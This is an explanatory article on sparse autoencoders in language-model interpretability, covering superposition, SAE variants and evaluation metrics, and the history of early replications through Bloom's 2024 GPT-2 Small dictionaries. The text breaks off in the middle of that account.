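# Replicating Sparse Autoencoder Results: Open Tools, Public Reproductions and the Negative Findings That Followed

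## Sparse autoencoders, and what it means to replicate a result about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computation. Outside groups began reproducing the first results in 2023 and soon made SAE training routine. Several of the larger claims held up less well when people tested them against simple alternatives. Whether an SAE result replicates therefore depends largely on which result it is, and replication is hard to judge without knowing what an SAE computes and how researchers score it.

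### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation. The simplest way to interpret this vector is one coordinate at a time. When each coordinate is the output of a single neuron, this sometimes works but often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer very little about what the model is processing from knowing that the neuron is active.

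*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the explanation that SAE research starts from. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but for very many that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks faintly active too. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and the network's non-linear steps can filter out the faint activity. On this account, a neuron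 responds to a mixture of features because its axis overlaps with many feature directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. A purely linear network never did this. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

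Polysemantic neurons do not prove the superposition hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

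### What an SAE computes

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, one can try to recover them from a large pile of activations without labels. The original design, in the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. E is the encoder matrix, with n rows and d columns, and n is usually many times larger than d. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is a list of n non-negative numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent. D is the decoder matrix, with d rows and n columns, and each column is the direction that one latent writes. The reconstruction x̂ is thus a weighted sum of directions plus the offset b. The full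 set of directions is the dictionary. (Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes the point at issue.)

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small over a large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Ideally, the penalty would apply to L0, the number of active latents. But L0 changes in jumps, so it has no slope for the training algorithm to follow, and the original design penalises the sum instead.

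Most later variants change how the SAE limits the number of active latents:

- The ReLU SAE is the design above.
- The TopK SAE, from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, keeps the k largest latents for each activation, sets the others to zero and drops the penalty.
- The BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, applies the limit to a whole batch, so that some tokens use more than k latents and others fewer.
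- The JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and penalises L0 itself with the help of an approximate gradient.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a small example, activations have two coordinates, and the SAE has three latents and offsets of zero. Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The activation to rebuild is (1.2, 1.6).

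| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | L0 | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third at 2 | 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First at 1.2, second at 1.6 | (1.2, 0) + (0, 1.6) = (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |

Both solutions are exact, so the reconstruction term does not favour either. The error is also zero when the third latent has any value t between 0 and 2, the first is 1.2 − 0.6t and the second is 1.6 − 0.8t. These activations sum to 2.8 − 0.4t, which is smallest at t = 2. For any λ above zero, using the third latent alone therefore gives the lowest loss among these exact solutions.

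The same example shows two known defects of the penalty. With only the third latent active, at value z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 0.2 the latent settles at 1.9 instead of 2, so the reconstruction is too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the JumpReLU variant partly to avoid this shrinkage. The second defect is that training can reduce the penalty by lengthening the decoder directions, unless their length is fixed. If the third direction were stretched to (1.2, 1.6), the latent would need only the value 1, and the penalty would halve without any change in L0 or the reconstruction. TopK has neither problem, but it doesn't always favor the sparser solution. At k = 1 it must use the third latent, while at k = 2 both solutions fit the limit and have the same loss.

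Suppose the first latent is active on French text, the second on legal text and the third on French legal text. The penalty favours the third whether the language model has a dedicated feature for French law or two general features that happened to coincide, because the preference comes from the SAE's objective, not from the model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard suite of SAE tests, describes a related problem that occurs in practice, called feature absorption. Where one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the sparser solution is one latent for pigs and another for mammals except pigs. As a result, a latent that seems to detect words starting with S may miss an arbitrary 5% of them.

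A trained SAE also has to compute its feature activations in a single pass through the encoder, without searching over combinations of features. Bricken and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately because they worried that stronger dictionary learning methods could recover structure from the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

### How researchers score a dictionary

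Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs are hard to evaluate because there are no ground-truth labels. Researchers use proxies instead, each of which leaves something out.

Explained variance is the most direct measure. It is 1 minus the total squared reconstruction error over many activations, divided by the total squared distance of those activations from their mean. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. People normally report it next to L0, since it is easy to reconstruct well with many active latents. Neither number depends on what the latents mean. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but would be of no interest. In a less extreme case from practice, Karvonen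 and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, did slightly worse than other SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity but much better on tests of whether separate concepts had separate latents.

Reconstruction cross-entropy brings the language model back in. The researcher runs the model, swaps the activation at one layer for x̂, lets the remaining layers finish, and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Many papers turn this into a percentage called loss recovered:

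(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. The score depends heavily on the choice of H₀. If H is 3.0, H* is 3.3 and H₀ is 10.0, the SAE recovers 6.7 out of 7.0, or 96%, largely because zeros raise the loss so much. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, but the resulting loss corresponded to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the latents are interpretable, since a network that merely copied x would achieve it.

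The main measure of interpretability is the automated interpretability score. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons, and SAE researchers adopted it. One language model is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. A second model, or the same one, is given the description and predicts where the latent will be active in new text. In simulation scoring, it predicts a value for each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it classifies whole passages as activating or non-activating. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares these scores with human ratings and reports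 rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This level of agreement makes the scores useful, but they are far from a substitute for human ratings.

A description can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that responds to "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers every true case but also many false ones. EleutherAI, an open research group, describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall over precision. Recall is the share of true cases that a description catches, and precision is the share of its predictions that are right. Simulation scoring also leaves out cause and effect, because predicting when a latent is active does not test what happens in the model when someone changes it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies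 both kinds of test to the explanations by Bills and colleagues, and finds that even the highest-confidence explanations have high error rates and little or no causal effect.

The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of an SAE's architecture with the effects of four pipeline choices: the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. On both language models they tried, the four choices together affected every score more than architecture did. For simulation scoring on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. The ten best latents on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another.

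A second audit is consistent with this, although its scores barely varied. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the automated interpretability test from SAEBench five times on one SAE with different seeds and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Each score is an average over many latents, so individual errors largely cancel. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages held fairly steady under most conditions while results for individual latents varied. The score can therefore support a claim about a whole dictionary if the pipeline stays the same, but it is poor evidence that a particular latent is among the best.

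Probes start from a concept instead of a latent. To build a linear probe, a researcher collects text labelled for some property, such as positive and negative reviews, records the language model's activations, and fits a classifier that outputs σ(w · x + v) for each activation x. The learned weights are w, the offset is v, and σ converts the result to a probability. A dense probe uses the whole activation. Good accuracy on held-out text shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict the label. It does not show that the language model uses this information, and the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property in the labelled data.

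A sparse probe is the same kind of classifier restricted to k latents of an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues choose the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, with k equal to 1, 2 or 5. If a single latent does well, the dictionary has isolated something close to that concept, even though the SAE was trained without the labels. Gao and colleagues ran a one-latent version over 61 classification tasks and acknowledged that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. People can only build labelled datasets for concepts they have thought of, and most latents in a large dictionary match no dataset. Sparse-probe accuracy also doesn't show that the SAE has helped, which requires comparison with a baseline, a simpler method applied to the same task and data.

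### Four things a replication can reproduce

A replication may test the training procedure. Someone who did not work on the original uses the published description or code to train an SAE on a model they choose, aiming for good reconstruction at the intended L0. This is harder than the equations suggest because latents tend to "die", meaning that they permanently stop activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with them. Replicators need to learn such techniques from papers, code or other researchers.

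A replication may instead aim to match the metric scores, which requires deciding how close is close enough. Chanin estimated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the gap exceeds noise. For SAEBench's original sparse probe with one latent, which uses 5 datasets, the threshold was 0.035 in accuracy. For a later version with 113 datasets and a more careful fitting procedure, it was 0.004. A difference of 0.02 from a published accuracy would therefore be within noise on the original probe but not on the later one. Comparing automated interpretability scores is of little use unless both studies used the same corpus and the same models.

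Reproducing the individual latents is a stricter standard than matching the scores, which can agree even when the latents differ. In the two-dimensional example, a second training run could end with (0.8, 0.6) as its third direction. It would rebuild (1.2, 1.6) exactly, with the third latent at 1.5 and the second at 0.7. Squared error is zero in both runs, but the latents differ, and so would their descriptions. To check for a match, researchers compare the angle between decoder directions, or how closely the latents' activations agree over the same text. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script latent in each of two separately trained language models, with a correlation of 0.91. That one pair does not show how much of the dictionary recurs.

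The last target is the claim people care about, that the latents are the model's own features or that they are useful for something. These are strictly two claims. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, distinguish whether a method recovers a known structure, whether a description of a latent makes good predictions, whether an explanation identifies computations the model really performs, and whether the method succeeds at a task. Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about which computations the model performs. In a counterexample the survey recounts, researchers edit a direction made of two parts. One part correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit carries a signal from the first part to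 the second and changes the model's answer through a route the model did not use before. Such an edit could still be good for controlling the model, so usefulness and truth about the mechanism need separate tests.

Careful work on the other three claims cannot settle the claim about the model's own features, because no list of true features exists for any real language model. Bricken and colleagues only conjectured that an ideal set exists and that an unlimited dictionary would return it, and Karvonen and colleagues and Chanin both give the missing list as the reason for relying on proxies. With synthetic data, the true features are known. Chanin made artificial activations by mixing 16,384 known directions, trained SAEs that never saw those directions, and could then compute how many they had found. At some settings, SAEs that had recovered the known features less well scored higher on one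 SAEBench metric, which measures how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier. Nobody can run the same check on the automated interpretability score, because the artificial features don't represent anything that words could describe.

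## The first replications, December 2022 to October 2023

The first test of SAEs as a remedy for superposition also used artificial activations with known features. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety lab, checked whether an SAE would find those features. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* responded to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The researchers were not confident of success, and thought it quite possible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

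### Recovering planted features

Sharkey and his co-authors generated the data from random directions that served as the true features, with twice as many directions as the space had dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of a few of these directions, with random coefficients. Some features occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together, as is probably true of real features.

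They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For every true feature they found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary, and then they averaged these best matches. The result is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, fⱼ)

Here g₁ to gₘ are the true features and the f's are the learned directions. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The true features' best matches have cosine similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. If the SAE also learns (−1, 0), the score stays at 0.9, because the average covers only the true features. A high MMCS therefore shows that the dictionary contains the true features, but the dictionary may also contain directions that are not true features.

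The SAE recovered nearly all the planted features across an almost tenfold range of sparsity penalties. Dictionaries up to eight times the size of the true feature set worked almost as well as one of the right size, which was encouraging because nobody knows the right size for a real model. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE still reconstructed the data accurately but recovered the features poorly, so low reconstruction error was not evidence that it had found them.

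### Trouble on a real model

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for signs that had accompanied good recovery on the toy data. One was agreement between dictionaries, which they measured by computing the MMCS with the smaller of two dictionaries in place of the true features. They reasoned that two dictionaries that had both found the true features should resemble each other, whereas two wrong ones could differ in many ways. They also counted dead latents, which on toy data appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, and looked for a range of penalties over which the loss hardly changed.

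They then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model, using activations from its MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. The model's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, had 256 dimensions. The results differed from those on the toy data. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the losses did not clearly indicate the right size, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions.

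One possible reading was that the dictionaries were still too small, which would mean that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream held more than 100,000 features. The three researchers called the evidence for this very weak. In a later comment on the Conjecture report, Sharkey regretted publishing the number, because many readers had made too much of it.

By the spring of 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge suspected that the earlier mismatch between real and toy data came from severely undertrained SAEs. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023) describes a new run on a tiny model with a 16-dimensional residual stream, in which the plots for real and toy data looked much more alike. Undertraining may well be the cause of the earlier mismatch, but the new run does not isolate it, because the toy data had also changed. According to the accompanying slides,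 *Minor sparse coding update*, it now had eight true features per dimension instead of two.

The update also gives an early estimate that a person could easily label roughly 600 of the latents. Sharkey and colleagues list 31 labels from a random sample, which give some idea of what the estimate involved. Some are clear, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". Six include the word "polysemantic", four of them with a question mark, and one latent may be dead. Another responds to the word "parking" and the token "Im".

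### The replications of June 2023

In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs (2023) announced in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* that they had replicated Conjecture's toy experiments. Conjecture had not released its proprietary code, so they published their own for others to test and extend. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné supplied some of the code that generates the data. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the toy result.

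Two weeks later, Cunningham and Riggs had moved on to real activations. They trained a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream, compared with 16 dimensions in Conjecture's tiny model, and fitted SAEs to the 128 neurons of one of its MLP layers. They reported that all the core results held up, including that dictionaries of different sizes again agreed on far more directions than the activations had dimensions.

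The dictionaries agreed only in part. Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical partner in the larger dictionaries. Most latents in a dictionary of 2,048 had no partner in one of 4,096, although the number with partners was higher than before. The similarity scores formed two groups, one close to 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4, which is roughly what random directions would give. An average such as the MMCS hides this split, because a middling score can come from a dictionary in which some latents recur almost exactly and the rest do not recur at all. Cunningham and Riggs also tested the undertraining explanation by training for longer. Agreement kept rising, but so slowly that they could not tell whether the larger dictionaries would ever converge.

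Cunningham and Riggs also found a mistake in the original code. Conjecture had reported that larger dictionaries need a larger penalty coefficient, λ, which meant searching over both settings at once. But the code divided λ by the number of latents, n, so the loss contained (λ/n)(z₁ + … + zₙ). Doubling n halved the penalty on every active latent, and λ had to double to make up for it. Once they removed the division, one value of λ worked for a wide range of sizes. Sharkey later agreed that the division was an error and had made good settings harder to find. A reader of the report would have had difficulty spotting the mistake without rebuilding the code, since the interaction between dictionary size and penalty looked like a property of the data.

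At this stage, Cunningham and Riggs were still judging interpretability by impression. They read the text on which latents were most active and usually saw a clear theme, but they had not yet compared latents systematically with neurons. A first comparison followed in July, when *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023) reported higher automated scores for SAE latents and described the results as still somewhat preliminary.

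### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published the fuller version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They moved from small models they had trained themselves to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream and again published their code. One training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

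They scored 150 SAE latents by the automated method of Bills and colleagues, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicting the activations. For comparison, they scored 150 directions from each of four simpler methods: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance) and independent component analysis (ICA, which looks for statistically independent directions). In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE latents scored far higher than all of these. The lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the SAE offered minimal improvement. The absolute scores were also modest. The first five latents of one dictionary, which the paper lists without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

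A second experiment tested whether changing the latents changes the model's predictions. The model reads a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents. They then ran it on the original sentence, replacing selected latents with the recorded values, and measured how closely the predictions matched those for the Vanessa version. Editing SAE latents produced a given shift with fewer and smaller changes than editing PCA components. This is better evidence than a description score that the latents are connected to the model's behaviour, but it concerns one simple task, with 50 examples used to choose the latents.

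The SAEs also lost a lot of information. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss increased by ln(40/25), or 0.47. The procedure had mixed success on MLP layers, where so many latents died that a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons might have fewer than half its latents active enough to score.

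Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model they felt they did not understand, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They used far more compute to train the SAEs, fitting dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and studied a 4,096-latent dictionary in detail.

*Towards Monosemanticity* tested both what activates a few hand-picked latents and what those latents do. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model more likely to write Arabic. These effects are separate evidence because the SAE had never received any information about the model's output.

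To find out whether ordinary latents were as clear, one of the authors scored latents and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which was which. He judged weak activations as well as strong ones, since many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the strong ones. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The loss recovered, a measure of how much of the layer the dictionary captured, was 79%.

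Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a second model yields the same dictionary, which the single Arabic pair had left open. They trained a second transformer from a different random seed and a matching SAE on it. They then matched each latent in the first dictionary to the one in the second whose activations correlated best with it. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for the same comparison between neurons, so much of the dictionary recurred in some form.

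In a control described in the paper's appendix, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Latents from the trained model scored higher in human evaluation, but those from the shuffled model had a higher median automated score, because many of them responded to a single token and were trivial to describe. A high automated score therefore did not prove that a latent reflected anything the model had learned.

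### How far the two papers replicate each other

The two teams worked in parallel and their papers differed in most details, so the overlap between them is less of a replication than it first appears. Both trained ReLU SAEs and concluded that the latents were easier to interpret than the alternatives. Bricken and colleagues welcomed "so many corroborating findings".

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
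|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer model trained for the study |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Activations used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Same weights (tied) | Separate weights |
| Dead latents | Left dead | Reset four times during training |
| Alternatives compared | Model's own coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA | Neurons |
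| Raters | GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 | One author; Claude |

Sharkey, who supervised the project by Cunningham and colleagues, objected when a reviewer described that work and Sharkey's own report as reproductions of Anthropic's results. He did not think the word was reasonable given their timing and contents. The objection is fair, since neither team tried to match the other's scores or looked for the other's latents, and there was little to match because they studied different models and different parts of the network.

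The two papers provide a conceptual replication, because the same broad claim held when almost every detail changed. For a claim as general as "SAE latents are more interpretable than neurons", this is arguably worth more than a second run of the same code. However, the two teams were not fully independent. Cunningham's team built directly on the Conjecture report, which Bricken had commented on before it was published, and Cunningham and Riggs gave feedback on Anthropic's draft. Both teams also relied on the scoring method of Bills and colleagues, so a flaw in that method would have affected both.

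### Nanda's open replication

Anthropic had trained its model on a public dataset to make the work easier to reproduce, and asked outside researchers to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, attempted a replication, and a summary of it appeared with the paper. His full write-up, Nanda (2023), *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, came with two trained SAEs, a tutorial and what he called a very rough training codebase.

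Nanda used an existing open model that also had one layer, but with 2,048 neurons and GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. His SAEs had 16,384 latents, eight per neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's main dictionary. He trained on 2 billion tokens, a quarter of Anthropic's number, in about 12 hours on one GPU. The first few attempts failed because the penalty was too strong and almost every latent died. Anthropic's researchers advised him to avoid putting tokens from the same passage in the same training batch.

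The finished SAE recovered 92% of the loss, measured against a baseline that replaces every activation with zeros. Nanda also reports that replacing every activation with the average one recovers 25%. Measured against that second baseline, the SAE recovers (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 89%.

Nanda concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. He looked at the first eight latents outside a large group that almost never fired, and six seemed interpretable. One responded to title case, as in headlines. Another responded to a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", and made "'ll" a more likely continuation. He said he had not studied the latents' interpretability rigorously. If the eight were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of interpretable latents would run from about 35% to 97%.

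#### The latents that almost never fired

The sample of eight also excluded the rare latents, the 60% or so of the dictionary that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These did not seem interpretable. If three quarters of the other 40% were interpretable, that would be 30% of the whole dictionary. Removing the rare latents lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%, so they contributed almost nothing to reconstruction.

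In Anthropic's dictionary, 4% of the latents were dead and 7% had ultra-low frequency. Nanda guessed that the gap arose because he had assigned new random weights to latents that had stopped firing. Anthropic instead found inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly, pointed each dead latent at one of them, and gave it a small encoder weight so that it fired only weakly at first. Bricken and colleagues had found that this worked better than random weights, so the guess is plausible.

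Nanda did not test that explanation, and there are other possible explanations. His code reset only latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents rose above that threshold and were no longer reset. The two percentages also use different cut-offs. Anthropic counted a latent as ultra-low only if it fired on fewer than one token in a million. By the end of training, most of Nanda's rare latents fired more than ten times as often as that, so Anthropic's definition would have excluded them. Both dictionaries had a distinct cluster of rare, useless latents, but the contrast between 60% and 7% exaggerates the measured difference.

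The rare latents had almost identical encoder directions, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one piece of text, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. When Nanda trained a second SAE with a different seed, its rare latents had nearly the same average encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the language model, since an accident of training should not recur, but he could not work out what it meant. He then trained an SAE that was not allowed to use the direction, and its rare latents clustered around a new one.

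A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents were dying. If training pushes useless latents to fire as rarely as possible, there may be one best direction for doing so, and every dying latent will move towards it. A few months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave a similar account, tracing the shared direction to a small number of neurons in the language model that are weakly active on all text. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset from each activation before encoding it, which leaves a nearly constant value for each of these neurons. A latent can keep itself switched off by putting weights of the opposite sign on them, which adds a constant negative amount to its input. If a latent never finds a useful direction, training pushes it towards these weights whenever it fires.

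Anthropic offered this as a potential explanation and asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. If it is correct, Nanda's 0.96 came from the training procedure acting twice on the same activations. Agreement between seeds rules out random accidents but not a systematic artefact. The cluster also depended on the setting. When Nanda used the same parameters on a two-layer model, and on the output of the MLP layer instead of its neurons, he got truly dead latents and few ultra-rare ones.

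#### Latents spread over many neurons

Nanda's other main finding was that most of the ordinary latents were spread across many neurons. If an SAE merely returned the model's neurons, each decoder direction would have most of its weight on one neuron. Nanda squared the weights of each direction and calculated the largest few's share of the total. About 4% of the latents were mostly a single neuron, and another 4% were mostly a group of up to ten. For the remaining 92%, the top ten neurons together held less than 35% of the total.

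This surprised Nanda, who had expected interpretable latents to involve few neurons. But Cunningham and Riggs had also seen no concentration on particular neurons in their 32-dimensional model, and Anthropic's Arabic latent had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The result fits the superposition hypothesis, but Nanda could not rule out that the SAE had added noise to much simpler directions.

Nanda also compared each latent's encoder direction with its decoder direction. The median cosine similarity was only 0.5, which supports Anthropic's choice to keep the two separate. Cunningham and colleagues had tied them without any drop in performance on the residual stream, but had noticed some drop on MLP layers, which Nanda was studying.

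Nanda warned that a bug might have affected all of these results. He had meant to keep the decoder directions at length 1, but the bug let the lengths drift, which can allow an SAE to lower its sparsity penalty without becoming sparser.

### What had been reproduced by the end of 2023

The training procedure had replicated best. Conjecture, Cunningham's group, Anthropic and Nanda had each trained SAEs on activations from different language models, mostly with their own code. Newcomers still depended on private advice, from Sharkey in one case and from Anthropic in another. This continued into 2024, when *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one of the first larger public releases, credited advice from Anthropic and others for its faster training.

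The qualitative result had also recurred. In every project, at least some latents responded to something a person could name, and where researchers made a comparison, latents usually did better than neurons or simpler decompositions. A few kinds of latent turned up repeatedly. Title-case detectors, for example, appeared in Riggs's, Anthropic's and Nanda's dictionaries, although the match is based on similar descriptions and nobody measured it. No one had tried to reproduce a published score on the same model. Apart from Anthropic's comparison of two transformers, no one had measured how many ordinary latents reappeared in a second run on a language model with only the seed changed.

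The evidence that typical latents were interpretable came from small samples. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model score 150 latents per dictionary. Anthropic's human scores covered 162 latents and neurons combined, so they included fewer than 5% of the 3,636 latents that were neither dead nor ultra-rare. Nanda's covered eight latents. All the human scorers judged latents from SAEs that they or their co-authors had trained.

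## Open dictionaries and training libraries, 2024 onwards

Recomputing someone else's SAE scores requires the SAE, and in 2023 there were few to download. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released twelve, covering every layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers had studied for years. Another researcher soon tried to reproduce the scores and got a very different number for one of them. The reason emerged only after several wrong guesses. Much of what people learned in such exchanges later became default settings in shared software, though some of it was lost.

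### Twelve dictionaries for GPT-2 Small

Bloom did the work in MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. He trained each dictionary on 300 million tokens of web text, and each has 24,576 latents, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. His post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, gives L0 values from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. GPT-2 Small's prediction loss was about 3.3, and it was between 3.32 and 3.57 when a reconstruction replaced one layer's activations.

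A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens, at a cost of perhaps $10. His new SAE, with 25,000 latents, took 3 hours on 300 million tokens and scored about as well. If training time is proportional to latents times tokens, the smaller run should take 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3 hours, as it did. This estimate is rough, because the time spent running GPT-2 depends only on the number of tokens. Still, it suggests that the training tricks did little to speed up each step. If they helped, it was by letting a smaller run score about as well.

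Bloom credited three tricks:

- Ghost gradients were meant to revive dead latents. Previously he had given dead latents new weights three times during training, and each time the loss jumped and he had to wait for it to settle. Ghost gradients, which Anthropic had described in a January 2024 update, add a term to the loss that pulls dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct.
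- Learning-rate warm-up makes the first training steps small. Conmy had found that this kept alive many latents that would otherwise die early.
- The third trick was to start the decoder offset b at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This seemed to prevent dense latents, which are active on more than one token in 100 or even one in 10. Dense latents seldom mean anything recognisable but help reconstruction a lot, so they had made earlier runs look better than they were. Anthropic had recommended this starting point in 2023, and Bloom simply hadn't implemented it. He also noted that the ordinary mean was possibly just as good.

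Within a day, a reader found that the ghost gradients in Bloom's code did not work. The input to a dead latent's ReLU is negative on every token, so the output is zero and has no slope for training to follow. Ghost gradients pass the input through an exponential function instead. An input of −2 then gives an output and a slope of about 0.14, so training can adjust the encoder weights. Bloom's code applied the ReLU first, which turned the −2 into 0. The exponential was then 1 for any negative input, so the slope was still zero.

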